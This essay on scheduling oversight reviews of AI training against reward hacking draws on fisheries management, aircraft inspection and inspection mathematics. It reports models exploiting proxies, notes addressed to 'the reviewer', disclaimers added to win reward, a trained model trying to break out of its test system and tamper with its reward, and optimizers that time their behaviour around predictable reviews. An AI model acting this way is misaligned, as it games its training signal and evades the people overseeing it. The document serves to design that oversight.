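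Changes to the training recipe substantially shifted when hacking began. Sampling more outputs per problem made it start earlier, because a rare hack was more likely to turn up and earn a reward. If one output in a thousand hacks, a batch of 256 has a 23 per cent chance of containing a hack, and a batch of 1,024 has a 64 per cent chance. Putting easy problems first also led to earlier hacking than many other orders. Deng and colleagues suggest this happens because the hard problems are then grouped at the end, where few correct solutions compete with the hacks.

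*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) reports a result that fits this explanation. Training on an easier set of problems throughout made hacking slower and less common. The hacking rate barely changed when they doubled the runs from 400 to 800 steps to check that they hadn't stopped too soon. So a training recipe can both delay hacking and lower the level at which it settles.

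Deng and colleagues also used the simulator to choose among hand-designed problem orders. In real training, onset came 96.6 per cent later on average with the four orders they picked than with four ordinary ones, and the model solved slightly more problems honestly before that point. The ordinary orders included one that put the most hackable problems first, so the gain over a sensible default may be smaller. Still, a change that nearly doubles the time to onset can make an old estimate useless, and one that shortens it could leave a once-adequate review schedule far too slow.

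Both sets of experiments used Qwen models, which may be slow to hack. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, which used about 750 coding problems and 26 kinds of exploit, Qwen models were very slow to learn to hack unless the prompt told them to look for hacks. When fine-tuned on examples of hacks, OpenAI's GPT-OSS models generalized the behavior to new problems much more readily than Qwen 3 models did. A developer shouldn't assume that a different model will start hacking at the same point in training as the models in these papers.

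### Why the earliest onsets matter most

A review scheduled for the median onset of hacking comes too late for half of all runs. The overseer needs to know the step by which only a small share of runs have begun to hack. Deng and colleagues therefore also predict the 20th percentile, the step by which one run in five has begun. Their loss for that prediction penalizes an overestimate four times as heavily as an underestimate of the same size, which is sensible when a late review does more harm than an early one.

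On this measure the simulator has almost no advantage. Its average loss was 0.079, against 0.083 for five real runs, and that difference came entirely from one recipe. The real runs did better across the other seven. A forecast 10 per cent too late, or about 39 per cent too early, would produce a loss of 0.079. The simulator is good at ranking recipes and predicting the typical run, but its advantage doesn't extend to the early onsets that should set the review schedule.

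Real proxies also tend to have several flaws, and exploitation begins when the first one is found. Suppose a reward model has six flaws, each with a 10 per cent chance of reaching onset before step 100. If they are independent, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.9^6, or 47 per cent, even though the median onset for each flaw could be many hundreds of steps.

Small samples provide little evidence about rare early failures. If ten pilot runs all pass step 100 without hacking, the true chance of hacking by then could still be as high as 26 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. Lowering that upper bound to 5 per cent takes 59 runs without hacking. Few developers will pay for 59 full-sized runs, so they have to use smaller models or a simulator and allow for the extra error.

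The definition of onset also matters, because the damage may be well under way by the time half of all outputs are hacks. If the odds of a hack double every seven steps, hacks go from 1 to 50 per cent of outputs in about 46 steps, and if the odds double every 180 steps, this takes about 1,200. An overseer who can detect an exploit at 1 per cent has that many steps before it reaches half of outputs, assuming that growth at low levels is no faster than the measured growth.

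### Measuring optimization by distance

When the learning rate changes, KL divergence is a better unit than training steps. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton plotted the true score against it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. A large reward model stood in for human judges, and they trained smaller proxies to imitate it. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the true score under reinforcement learning followed

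true score = d × (u − v × log d)

where u and v are constants that they fitted to the data. The score rises, peaks at d = e^(u/v − 1) and then falls. The curve tells a developer roughly how much optimization a proxy can stand. It doesn't date the discovery of any particular exploit, as CHERRL and SimHack do.

Later work extended the curves. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits methods that train on preferences directly, with no separate reward model. Doing without a reward model is therefore no protection against overoptimization. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the limit depends on the amount of preference data, which the 2022 work had left unclear. If M is the number of comparisons that trained the reward model and K is the KL divergence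 the developer allows, real improvement grows roughly with

√(the smaller of K and log M)

Once K passes about log M, further optimization adds no real quality and risks hacking. The formula closely fitted the results of experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons.

More data therefore adds little time. Going from 10,000 comparisons to 100,000 raises log M from 9.2 to 11.5. In the 2022 experiments, KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps without a penalty. Together, these results suggest that ten times the data would allow about 12 per cent more steps. This estimate is rough because Aouad and colleagues tested simpler selection methods than reinforcement learning, which uses far more KL divergence for the same gain.

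### Slow exploitation at sea

Fishing fleets exploit their proxy, catch per unit effort (CPUE), over decades. Better equipment and growing skill raise catchability a little each year, a trend fisheries scientists call effort creep. In the formula CPUE = a × biomass^b, effort creep raises a, while hyperstability depends on b, so a fishery can have both.

Deng Palomares and Daniel Pauly reviewed 51 estimates of the trend in 2019. Most lay between 2 and 4 per cent a year, according to Hoyle (2024), in *Effort creep in longline and purse seine CPUE*, a paper written for tuna assessments. The University of British Columbia, where Palomares and Pauly work, gives the average as 2 per cent. For a steady annual rate g,

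doubling time = log 2 ÷ log(1 + g)

The doubling time is 35 years at 2 per cent and about 18 at 4 per cent. An overseer needs to act long before then. If the agency ignores the creep, its estimate of a constant stock will be 20 per cent too high after about nine years at 2 per cent, or after fewer than five at 4 per cent.

The estimates depend on how long each study lasted. Palomares and Pauly fitted the equation

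annual creep (per cent) = 13.8 × years^(−0.511)

which gives 4.3 per cent for a ten-year study and 1.3 per cent for a hundred-year one. They suggest that short studies often follow the arrival of an important new device, which would make their estimates too high for general use. Hoyle points to a bias in the other direction: long studies tend to miss equipment added to existing boats and the gradual build-up of knowledge. He advises assessors to try a range of rates and notes that zero is rarely plausible.

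A steady average also hides jumps. Hoyle cites an estimate that better radio communication doubled the fishing power of Japanese purse seiners (boats that encircle schools with a net) during the 1950s. In Australia's northern prawn fishery, boats with satellite navigation but no plotter caught 4 per cent more than boats with neither. With a plotter, the advantage was 7 per cent in the first year and 12 per cent by the third, as crews learned to use it. This fleet also went through discovery and growth, and an agency that knew when boats had bought plotters could have brought its next check forward.

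### How to make the estimate

For AI training, a developer can combine these methods as follows.

1. Choose a clean reference score that plays no part in training, and check it against people. In CHERRL, two of the researchers graded a sample of answers themselves and differed from the clean judge by 0.095 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. A reference can share the proxy's weaknesses. On Arena-Hard, a general benchmark that a language model grades, the VerInstruct model that had learned self-praise scored 10.5 and the one trained without any planted bias scored 8.5. On a test of instruction-following, the order was 23.7 to 33.3.

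2. Run several pilots with the planned proxy and recipe, using a smaller model if necessary, and continue some of them well past the planned length. Ask the model outright to exploit the proxy as well, to learn which exploits it can already carry out. For exploits too rare to show up in samples, EleutherAI's *reward hacking indicators* describes a shortcut: write the opening of a train of thought that leads to the exploit, and let the model finish it. Multiplying the model's probability of writing that opening by the share of completions that hack gives an estimate for that route. If the two are 1 in 100,000 and one half, ordinary sampling would need about 200,000 outputs to find a single case.

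3. In each pilot, note the first step at which the exploit passes a low threshold, such as 5 per cent of outputs, and enter runs without hacking as later than their final step. Then fit a line to the log odds to get the growth rate. Keep a separate record for each exploit.

4. Report the early end of the discovery times and the fast end of the growth rates, along with the number of runs behind them. With invented figures, the result might read: "No hacking before step 90 in ten pilots, so the chance of earlier hacking is at most 26 per cent; odds double every 7 to 20 steps." At those rates an exploit would go from 1 to 20 per cent of outputs in 32 to 93 steps. Repeat the pilots whenever the recipe changes.

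A fishery can't run pilot fleets, but it can compare commercial catch rates with a research survey over the same years and fit the yearly change in their ratio. Both series are noisy, so several years may pass before a creep of 2 per cent stands out. Where no survey exists, as in most tuna fisheries, assessors can compare boats that have new equipment with boats that don't. Hoyle warns that this estimate will usually be too low, because the records leave out much of what makes a crew better at finding fish.

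## Add up the delays between a change and its correction

Whether an exploit spreads too fast depends on how long a correction takes to arrive. This lag, L, is the sum of several delays, and analysis is often not the longest of them. The best-documented lags are in fisheries, where they commonly last for years and sometimes continue long after scientists have recommended a cut in fishing.

### The stages of a lag

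*Effects of Assessment Frequency and Data-Management Lag on Fishery Management Performance* (Sylvia, 2015) describes the steps from collecting data to setting catch limits for fish stocks off the Mid-Atlantic coast of the United States. Staff enter and check the data and work out the ages of sampled fish. Updating an existing stock assessment then takes weeks to months, building a new one takes longer, and peer review can add two or three months. The proposed catch limit then goes through a scientific committee, a drafting committee, the regional council, public hearings and the federal fisheries agency. Public comment and rule-making can take a year or more. In most US regions, the whole process can take up to three years.

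AI training has equivalent stages:

| Stage | Quota fishery | AI training |
|---|---|---|
| Collect | Survey the stock, gather catch records | Sample outputs and label them |
| Analyse | Check the data, age the fish, run and review the assessment | Separate real exploits from broken or merely difficult tasks |
| Decide | Committees, public comment, minister or agency | Rule on each flagged problem, approve a change |
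| Put into effect | Start fishing under the new quota | Retrain the reward model or repair the environment, then resume training |

An overseer can measure the lag by recording five dates for each past correction: the last observation in the data, the start of the analysis, its result, the decision, and the day the correction took effect. The gap between the first two is easy to overlook because data can sit unread. In August 2026, the AI company Anthropic discovered that an early version of one of its Claude models had broken into outside computer systems during a security test in January. The test record had existed for seven months, and an earlier search for such incidents had missed it.

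Recording a separate date for each stage also shows where time can be saved. As an invented example, suppose labelling takes two days, analysis one, waiting for a reviewer four, approval one, and repair and testing two. The lag is ten days, or 400 steps if the run continues at 40 steps a day. Labelling twice as fast would save one day, while adding a second reviewer might save three or four.

Some corrections can take effect only on fixed dates. According to Charles (1995), in *The Atlantic Canadian Groundfishery*, managers almost never changed a quota during the fishing season, and one rule forbade any change if the quota was already above the target level. Managers who received a warning just after the season opened would therefore wait most of a year to change the quota. Managers of Pacific salmon, by contrast, sometimes opened and closed fisheries from one day to the next as they learned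 how many fish had arrived.

### Why a shorter interval does not shorten the lag

Reviewing more often starts the process more often, but each correction still has to go through every stage. Suppose an agency assesses a stock every T years with a lag of L years, and keeps the quota fixed in between. The quota rests on data L years old in its first year and L + T − 1 years old in its last, so

average age of the data = L + (T − 1) ÷ 2

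An extra year of lag makes the data behind every quota a year older, while an extra year between assessments adds only half a year on average. With a three-year lag, managers work from three-year-old data even if assessments are annual.

Sylvia tested interval and lag separately in a simulation. Assessments took place every one, two, three, five, seven or ten years, with a lag of one, two or three years. Each run covered 30 years of unregulated fishing and then 50 years of management. During the management years, a standard assessment model estimated the stock from noisy data and a fixed rule set the quota. Sylvia ran 1,000 simulations of the combinations for a fast-growing stock modelled on summer flounder and a slow-growing one modelled on spiny dogfish, with both good and poor data.

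For the fast-growing stock with good data, each extra year of lag reduced the average catch by about 2 per cent, and each extra year between assessments reduced it by about 1 per cent. With poor data, the losses were 4 and 3 per cent respectively. The average age of the data explains the good-data results well. It is three years for annual assessments with a three-year lag, assessments every three years with a two-year lag, and assessments every five years with a one-year lag. All three gave a median catch about 95 per cent as large as annual assessments with a one-year lag did. The three combinations with an average age of four years all gave about 91 per cent.

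The formula works less well for the slow-growing stock. When the data were good, assessing the stock every year with a three-year lag kept its biomass at 96 per cent of the level reached with a one-year lag. Assessing it every five years with a one-year lag kept it at only 91 per cent of that level, although the average age of the data was the same. One possible reason is that the last quota in each five-year cycle was based on five-year-old data.

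These losses are modest, and other studies found smaller ones. *Effects of Assessment Frequency and Data Lag* (Sylvia, Wiedenmann and colleagues, 2014), an earlier version of the work, reported differences in catch of less than 1 per cent on average when assessments were highly accurate, although longer lags still made overfishing more likely. Sylvia also cites Li and colleagues, who saw no reason to rush data collection and management because a second year of lag made so little difference. But data lag and long gaps between assessments compound each other. In Sylvia's simulation, an extra year of lag raised the probability of overfishing by about 2 per cent when assessments were frequent and by 6 per cent when they were seven or ten years apart.

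Shortening the lag isn't worthwhile if it ruins the data, since going from good to poor data reduced the catch by about 20 per cent. Determining the ages of sampled fish is slow, so Sylvia tested running the assessment before the latest year's ages were complete, filling the gaps with age and length data from earlier years. Versions with some age information for both the catch and the survey performed about as well as an assessment that had the full data a year earlier.

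The North Pacific Fishery Management Council, which oversees fisheries off Alaska, keeps the lag to one year for most of them. It receives catch reports during the season, and for some species its scientists determine the ages of only the survey fish from the latest year. It also uses projections to set catch limits two years ahead, so that public comment is over before the new data arrive. AI developers could copy this last step by agreeing in advance which changes an engineer may make without further approval.

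### Documented delays of 2 to 25 years

Real managers often don't apply the rule on schedule, whereas those in Sylvia's simulation always do. *How long can fisheries management delay action* (Brown, Fulton and colleagues, 2012) collects examples of the time between scientific advice and action, or between one review and the next. They are sorted here by cause.

| Cause | Fishery | Delay |
|---|---|---|
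| Protecting fishers' short-term profits | Lake IJsselmeer, Netherlands | 15–25 years, continuing in 2008 |
| Scientific uncertainty | North Pacific minke whale | 12 years |
| Scientific uncertainty | Orange roughy, south-east Australia | 5–7 years |
| Timetable for reviews | Whales, under the International Whaling Commission | 5 years |
| Timetable for reviews | Australian Commonwealth fisheries | 3–5 years |
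| Timetable for reviews | North Sea sharks and rays | 2 years |
| Not stated | North Sea cod | 8 years, continuing in 2009 |
| Not stated | North Sea herring | 5 years |

Some of these figures are review intervals. The two years for sharks and rays are the gap between assessments, and the five years for whales are the gap between reviews of management strategy. More frequent reviews would shorten both, but they would have done little for Lake IJsselmeer, where managers delayed cuts in fishing to protect fishers' income. For orange roughy, uncertainty about the species' biology led to a long debate over sustainable catch limits, and several stocks had collapsed by the time the recommended limits took effect.

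The causes also overlap, because people who would lose from a cut can use uncertain science as a reason to ask for more study. Brown and colleagues don't claim that their list is complete, so it can't show how long a typical delay is. They compiled it for a simulation in which delays of more than five years made collapse more likely when a stock's growth rate was falling. The list still gives an overseer reason not to estimate L only from the time the analysis takes.

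### Half of each cut, all of each increase

Tightening a limit can take longer than loosening it. Until 1992, managers of cod, haddock and other groundfish in Atlantic Canada followed what they called the 50% rule. Charles explains that if scientists advised a cut of 10,000 tonnes, managers cut 5,000 tonnes in the first year. If the advice allowed an increase, managers could make all of it at once.

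The rule was meant to limit the harm to fishing communities. The government's *Report on the Status of Groundfish Stocks in the Canadian Northwest Atlantic* records that fishing was known to exceed the target rate from at least 1987. Stocks were high then and enough young fish were joining them, so an abrupt cut did not seem urgent.

If the advice stays the same, halving the gap every year works fairly quickly. Half of the gap is left after one year, a quarter after two and about 6 per cent after four. If the stock keeps shrinking, however, the advised catch falls again before the quota reaches it. When the advice falls by a constant share d each year, and d is less than one half, the quota settles at

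(1 − d) ÷ (1 − 2d)

times the advised catch. The quota stays 12.5 per cent too high if the advice falls by 10 per cent a year, and 33 per cent too high if it falls by 20 per cent.

The rule also turns random error into extra fishing. Suppose the right quota is always 100,000 tonnes, but noisy assessments alternate between 90,000 and 110,000. Managers raise the quota to 110,000 one year, cut it only to 100,000 the next, and then raise it again. The quota averages 105,000 tonnes, even though the assessments average 100,000. More frequent reviews would not remove this bias, and noisier ones would make it worse.

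CAFSAC's *Advice on the Management of Groundfish Stocks* (1990) gave a 1991 northern cod catch of 100,000 tonnes at the target fishing rate and 150,000 tonnes under the 50% rule. CAFSAC, the committee of scientists that advised the Canadian government, considered both catches biologically acceptable because it expected the many cod born in 1986 to enlarge the spawning stock. The fishery closed in July 1992.

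The quota could exceed even the halfway point between the scientists' recommendation and the previous quota. Charles reports that scientists recommended 125,000 tonnes for 1990, when the previous quota was 235,000. Halfway would have been 180,000 tonnes, but the minister chose 197,000 after consulting the industry and other ministers.

Charles traces such decisions to where officials placed the burden of proof. In the mid-1980s, scientists began to notice that they had overestimated many stocks year after year, but nobody could prove how much difference this made, so quotas stayed as they were. An overseer should therefore record delays in tightening and loosening separately, and plan reviews around the delay in tightening. An average of the two would understate the delay in correcting a proxy that has gone wrong.

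### The cost of waiting

Shertzer and Prager (2007), in *Delay in fishery management*, simulated a range of depleted fisheries to test the effects of postponing catch cuts. After longer delays, managers had to make larger cuts and keep them for more years to bring spawning fish back to the level that supports the maximum sustainable yield. Prompt action led to faster recovery and a higher total catch over time, so managers who postpone a cut to protect catches may end up reducing them.

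Delay caused collapse most often either when the remaining fish reproduced less successfully once the stock became thin, or when boats caught juveniles and catchability changed with the density of fish without the assessors knowing. The second condition resembles the hyperstability seen in northern cod, and it suggests that a corrupted proxy makes each year of lag more dangerous.

*The cost of management delay* (Mangin, Cisneros-Mata and colleagues, 2017) estimates that waiting five years before a comprehensive reform of 28 Mexican fisheries would reduce average annual profits over a 20-year period by 51 million US dollars. The model assumes that managers have perfect information and that the fleets subject to reform comply fully, so the figure is a rough guide at best. The paper also cites a review of 154 fish populations by Pinsky and Byler, which found that the severity of overfishing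 best explained collapses and its duration best explained long-term depletion. This evidence from real stocks suggests that a short lag alone won't protect a target from very intense exploitation.

### Delays in AI training

When a reward model is at fault, people have to label outputs that contain the exploit, and developers have to retrain and test the reward model. The correction takes effect only when the policy resumes training against the new version. When the fault is in an environment (a training task, the software the model works in, and the checks that determine its reward), developers first have to work out what is wrong.

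This diagnosis can take time because an exploit isn't the only reason for a strange result. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes automated judges that examined coding tasks no attempt had solved, to distinguish hard tasks from ones with missing requirements, broken software or faulty grading. Other judges checked whether successful attempts had exploited gaps in the tests.

Repairs can also extend well beyond the first case. *Maco-RL* (2026) reports that models were copying reference solutions left inside coding environments. The fix involved removing version history, build files, installed copies of the projects and parallel source folders that revealed the solutions. The test files also had to be isolated and restored before scoring, in case a model had changed them. The same kinds of leak appeared in two training environments and two benchmarks.

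Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) is the most detailed public account of such a process under pressure. Anthropic noticed only late in training that an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, tended to reward hack. It then built tools to detect unwanted behaviour, which grew from a handful of classifiers into an automated review of every environment before and during training.

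In February 2026 Anthropic saw signs of reward hacking in a model called Mythos Preview. The model was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code and replies, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It was also adding excessive disclaimers to gain a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training, changed the environments and resumed from an earlier checkpoint. A fishery can't undo damage this way, but a developer sometimes can, even after release, as OpenAI did when it withdrew an update to GPT-4o in 2025.

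By spring, Anthropic was producing environments faster than its systems could check them. A person had to judge each flagged environment, and reward hacks and configuration errors "started outpacing our ability to filter or fix them". Deng and colleagues cite this as evidence that review and repair can remain a bottleneck even after developers detect the hacks.

The delay keeps growing for as long as automated checks flag environments faster than reviewers can deal with them. Suppose, with invented figures, that the checks flag 50 environments a week and reviewers can deal with 40. After 20 weeks, 200 are waiting, and a newly flagged environment will wait five weeks for a decision. Running the checks more often won't shorten the queue, and may lengthen it by producing more false alarms for the same reviewers.

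In April Anthropic froze all changes to its production environments for about a month. During the freeze it flagged more than 10 per cent of the environments in use, for problems ranging from reward hacking to broken tasks, and reinstated them only after repair. Staff also rebuilt the underlying software, partly because some runs had accidentally trained on the model's written reasoning, which can teach a model to hide its reasoning. All rewards and environments must now follow an agreed specification, and every repaired environment needs a new certificate before it can be used in another training run.

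The certificate reverses the burden of proof in Canada's quota system. A flawed environment stays out of training until someone shows that it works, so a slow repair delays the model's training on that task but doesn't prolong the exploitation. This protection depends on people taking the flags seriously. Anthropic found that reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct flags as false alarms, which left flawed environments in training too long, and it is tightening the criteria for dismissal. Other flawed environments were never detected.

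To see what such flaws can do, the company trained a model on 80 real environments that earlier models had exploited or that reviewers had found exploitable. In simulations, the model tried to break out of its test system, attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward. It misbehaved more than it had before this training, and more than several of the company's public models. The experiment concentrated the flaws, so it doesn't show how much harm a few bad environments would do if they stayed in an ordinary training run for a few extra weeks.

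After disclosing security incidents in July, Anthropic paused its higher-risk environments again, this time for several weeks while it built a new classifier. Most training had resumed by the end of August, but some environments were still waiting for human review. The company doesn't say how long flagged environments typically waited at any stage, so outsiders can't calculate its lag or tell how much the April changes shortened it.

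## Calculate the interval between reviews

Once an overseer has estimated the speed of exploitation and the lag, they can calculate the interval using two rules. The safety rule applies when exploitation must not pass some limit, and it gives the longest interval at which a correction still arrives in time. The cost rule is for exploitation that is merely expensive, and it balances the losses against the cost of reviewing. Where both kinds of harm are possible, the overseer should calculate both intervals and use the shorter one. Both rules are simple models, and their results are no more accurate than the estimates used.

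### The safety rule

Exploitation can become detectable at any time, and the worst time is just after a review. The next review then comes T steps later, the one after that 2T steps later, and the mth review mT steps later. Suppose the overseer needs m looks to be reasonably sure of noticing the exploit, and the correction takes effect L steps after the last of them. All of this has to fit inside the response window:

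mT + L ≤ W, so T ≤ (W − L) ÷ m

For the state reading test described earlier, W is 36 months and L is 24 months, so a single look gives an interval of 12 months.

The US Naval Air Systems Command schedules aircraft inspections in nearly the same way. Its maintenance manual, *Naval Aviation RCM Process* (2016), takes the time between when inspectors can first detect a defect, such as a crack, and when the part fails, and divides it by the number of inspections needed. Before dividing, the manual subtracts the time to correct the defect, but only if mechanics can't repair the part at once and the aircraft keeps flying without restrictions or monitoring in the meantime. Likewise, if developers pause a training run as soon as a review finds hacking, L covers only the steps between taking the sample and the pause.

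The manual also has a formula for the number of looks. If one inspection finds an existing defect with probability θ, then m independent inspections all miss it with probability (1 − θ)^m. Setting this equal to an acceptable probability P gives

m = log P ÷ log(1 − θ)

which the overseer rounds up. A common rule of thumb in maintenance is to inspect at half the window, but Reliabilityweb's *RCM On-Condition Task Interval Determination* shows how far short this can fall. Its example is a structure held together by 12 hidden bolts, which may collapse about two years after the first one starts to loosen. An inspector notices a loose bolt 90 per cent of the time, and the owner will accept a 1 in 100,000 chance of collapse. The formula gives five inspections in the two years, or one every 0.4 years, where the rule of thumb would give one a year. Accepting ten times the risk lengthens the interval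 only to about half a year.

The safety rule assumes that no window is shorter than W, that the looks are independent, that the first correction works, and that a correction in progress doesn't delay the next review.

### A worked example

The figures here are invented. Developers can detect a reward hack once it appears in 5 per cent of outputs, and they consider 20 per cent intolerable. The share grows by 0.4 percentage points a step, so

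W = (20 − 5) ÷ 0.4 = 37.5 steps

At each review they draw 32 outputs at random and examine them all. If 5 per cent of outputs contain the hack, the probability that the sample includes at least one is

1 − 0.95^32 = 0.81

With two reviews the probability is 1 − 0.19², or 0.96. The developers will accept a 5 per cent chance of missing the hack, so they need two looks. If the lag is 10 steps,

T ≤ (37.5 − 10) ÷ 2 = 13.75

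and they should review at least every 13 steps.

This answer is cautious because it assumes the hack stays in 5 per cent of outputs. The hack keeps spreading, and by the second review it is in more than 10 per cent. If we account for this growth, the chance that both reviews miss it is under 0.5 per cent, even with the worst timing.

The developers could instead examine 64 outputs every 27 steps, which takes about the same amount of labelling and has the same nominal 96 per cent chance of success. With the worst timing, the single large sample comes when the hack has barely passed 5 per cent, and it misses the hack about 3 per cent of the time. Two small samples do better because the second is taken after the hack has grown. The large sample might still be better if each review has a high fixed cost, such as assembling a panel of experts.

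The same arithmetic gives the sample size for a single look. To find a behaviour that occurs in a share p of outputs with 95 per cent probability, the sample must contain at least

log 0.05 ÷ log(1 − p)

outputs. That is 59 outputs for a behaviour at 5 per cent and 299 for one at 1 per cent. Detecting the hack at 1 per cent would add 10 steps to the window in this example, at the price of examining five times as many outputs.

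### When no interval is short enough

If the lag is 40 steps, the rule gives (37.5 − 40) ÷ 2, which is negative. The correction would arrive 2.5 steps too late even if the developers examined every output immediately. A lag of 36 steps is hardly better, because they would have to review the outputs every three quarters of a step.

Fisheries can reach the same point even when the proxy is exploited much more slowly. Suppose improving equipment inflates the estimate of a stock by 4 per cent a year, and the agency can detect an error of 10 per cent but can't accept one of 30 per cent. The error takes about 4.3 years to grow from 10 to 30 per cent. A lag of three years leaves 1.3 years for reviews, which is enough for one annual survey but not two. At 2 per cent a year, the error takes 8.4 years to grow that much, which leaves 5.4 years after the lag, so two reviews could be 2.7 years apart.

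NAVAIR recommends first looking for a sign that appears earlier. For the developers with the 40-step lag, detecting the hack when it appears in 1 per cent of outputs would extend the window to 47.5 steps and allow a review every seven steps, provided each review examined 299 outputs. A review of 32 outputs would detect a behaviour that rare only 28 per cent of the time, so they would need ten reviews, which is too many to fit in the window.

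If no earlier sign exists, the manual's other options include replacing the part at a fixed age whatever its condition, redesigning it and restricting how the aircraft operates. A safety task has to reach the acceptable probability of failure "regardless of cost or operational impact". An overseer in this position therefore has to shorten the lag, slow the optimizer or change the proxy, rather than settle for the shortest interval the budget allows.

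### The cost rule

Often no single level of exploitation is intolerable, and the damage simply grows. Suppose that a review costs c and that each correction takes effect at once and brings the loss back to zero. The loss per step then rises by a with every step, so t steps after a correction it is at. Over an interval of T steps the loss adds up to aT² ÷ 2. Spread over the interval and added to the cost of the review, this gives an average cost per step of

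c ÷ T + aT ÷ 2

A longer interval reduces the first term and increases the second. The derivative, −c ÷ T² + a ÷ 2, is zero when

T = √(2c ÷ a)

If a review costs $100 and the loss per step grows by 50 cents each step, the best interval is √400, or 20 steps. Reviews then cost $5 a step, and exploitation costs another $5. These two costs are always equal at the best interval, so if reviews cost far more than the exploitation between them, they are probably too frequent.

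The interval does not need to be exact. One that is twice or half the best length raises the total cost by only 25 per cent, and misjudging *a* by a factor of two raises it by about 6 per cent. This helps because few overseers could put a precise price on a slightly misleading reading test or a chatbot that flatters its users.

Engineers reached the same formula from a different problem. In 1963 Barlow, Hunter and Proschan asked how often to check a machine whose failure shows only when someone looks. Kaio and Osaki (1988), in *Inspection policies*, set out the assumptions: each check is instantaneous, never misses a failure and doesn't wear the machine out, and the process ends when a check finds the failure. Each check has a fixed cost, and so does each hour of undetected failure.

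If a failure is equally likely at any moment between two checks, it goes unnoticed for T ÷ 2 on average. Nakagawa's *Inspection Policies*, a chapter on the mathematics of such checks, derives the approximate best interval from this:

T = √(2cμ ÷ k)

where μ is the average time to failure and k is the loss per unit of time until someone notices. This is the cost rule with a = k ÷ μ. The rule therefore also covers an exploit that appears suddenly at an unknown time and does constant damage from then on. If exploits take 1,000 steps to appear on average, a check costs 10 and an unnoticed exploit costs 1 a step, the formula gives 141 steps. The exact solution for a constant risk is 138.

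When the risk changes over time, the number of checks per step should be proportional to the square root of the risk, so if the risk quadruples, checks should be twice as frequent. In one of Nakagawa's examples, where the risk of failure rises steadily, the first check comes after 206 units of time and the second 102 units later. By the fourteenth check, the gap has shrunk to 47 units. An overseer doesn't have to compute such a schedule exactly. Kaio and Osaki compared three approximate methods with the optimum in a numerical example, and the cost of each was less than half a per cent above the optimum.

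Kaio and Osaki also studied checks that can miss a failure or raise a false alarm. With a constant risk of failure, the best schedule has a long first gap followed by shorter, equal ones. The first gap is longer because a new machine is known to work, whereas one that has passed an imperfect check may already have failed. A longer first gap is therefore justified for a newly revised proxy only if the overseer has good evidence that the revision worked. If nobody knows the probability of failure, Keller's *Optimum Checking Schedules for Systems Subject to Random Failure* gives a schedule that minimizes the worst-case cost.

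### How lag affects the cost rule

A correction removes only the exploitation that the overseer saw in the data. By the time it takes effect, L more steps of exploitation have built up. Under linear growth, the loss per step therefore runs from aL to a(L + T), where without a lag it ran from zero to aT. The average cost per step becomes

c ÷ T + aL + aT ÷ 2

The new term, aL, doesn't contain T, so the best interval is still √(2c ÷ a). In the $100 example, a lag of 10 steps raises the total from $10 to $15 a step, and changing the interval can't reduce the added $5.

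Exploits often spread faster than linearly, at least at first. Suppose the loss per step is g just after a perfectly up-to-date correction and then grows exponentially at rate r. The average cost per step is

c ÷ T + g × e^(rL) × (e^(rT) − 1) ÷ (rT)

Setting the derivative with respect to T to zero and writing x for rT gives

e^x (x − 1) + 1 = (cr ÷ g) × e^(−rL)

The equation has no simple solution, but you can find x by trial in a spreadsheet. The left side increases with x, and a longer lag reduces the right side, so the best interval gets shorter. The lag multiplies every later loss by e^(rL), so each review prevents more loss at the same cost.

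With c = 100, r = 0.05, g = 1 and no lag, the right side is 5, so x is 1.72 and T is about 34 steps. A lag of 20 steps reduces the right side to 1.84, x to 1.24 and T to about 25 steps.

However, reviewing more often offsets little of the lag's effect. Without a lag, the total is 5.6 per step. With a lag of 20 steps, it is 10.1 if the overseer keeps the old interval and 9.4 if they shorten it to 25. In this example, an overseer with money to spend should use it to reduce the lag.

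The table shows the three worked examples at different lags. Their figures are unrelated, so only the change down each column matters.

| Lag (steps) | Longest interval, safety rule | Best interval, linear loss | Best interval, exponential loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 | 20 | 34 |
| 10 | 13 | 20 | 29 |
| 20 | 8 | 20 | 25 |
| 30 | 3 | 20 | 21 |
| 40 | None | 20 | 17 |

The cost rule always produces an interval, even when the lag is so long that reviews can't prevent serious harm, so it should never be the only calculation when some outcome is unacceptable.

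### Fixed or unannounced dates

Both rules assume that the optimizer behaves the same way whether or not a review is near, which is true of a machine but may not be true of people. *Random inspection schedules with non-decreasing intensity* (Viscolani, 1992) gives the example of a taxpayer who hides income. If the evasion leaves no trace and the taxpayer knows when the inspector is coming, they can start paying just before the visit and stop afterwards. Inspections on a fixed schedule would then find nothing, however short the interval.

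The usual remedy is to make the review dates random. In the purest version, the chance of a review is the same at every step, so past review dates don't help the optimizer predict the next one. *Statistical Constraints* (2014) calls this a "memoryless" plan and shows how to build a timetable for five inspectors that comes close to it.

Random review dates are wasteful if the optimizer wouldn't have anticipated fixed ones. When reviews come every T steps on average, a problem goes unnoticed for an average of T steps with memoryless dates and T ÷ 2 with fixed ones. Under linear growth, the cost per step with memoryless dates becomes c ÷ T + aT, so the best average interval shrinks to √(c ÷ a) and the total cost is 41 per cent higher than with fixed dates. The difference is larger under exponential growth because a few long gaps cause most of the loss. With r at 0.05, the average loss in the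 model is infinite once the average gap reaches 20 steps. Real losses stop growing at some point, but the long gaps still cause most of them.

Memoryless reviews also undermine the safety rule. In the worked example, 27.5 steps were available for two reviews. If memoryless reviews come every 13 steps on average, there is a 12 per cent chance that none will fall within that time.

A compromise is to divide the run into equal blocks and review at one random step in each. The gap between consecutive reviews is then always less than two blocks, and any stretch of m + 1 blocks contains at least m reviews. The worked example needs blocks of nine steps, since 3 × 9 + 10 is just under 37.5. Making reviews less predictable therefore means reviewing every nine steps on average instead of every 13. An optimizer that knows the system can still predict that no second review will follow in the same block.

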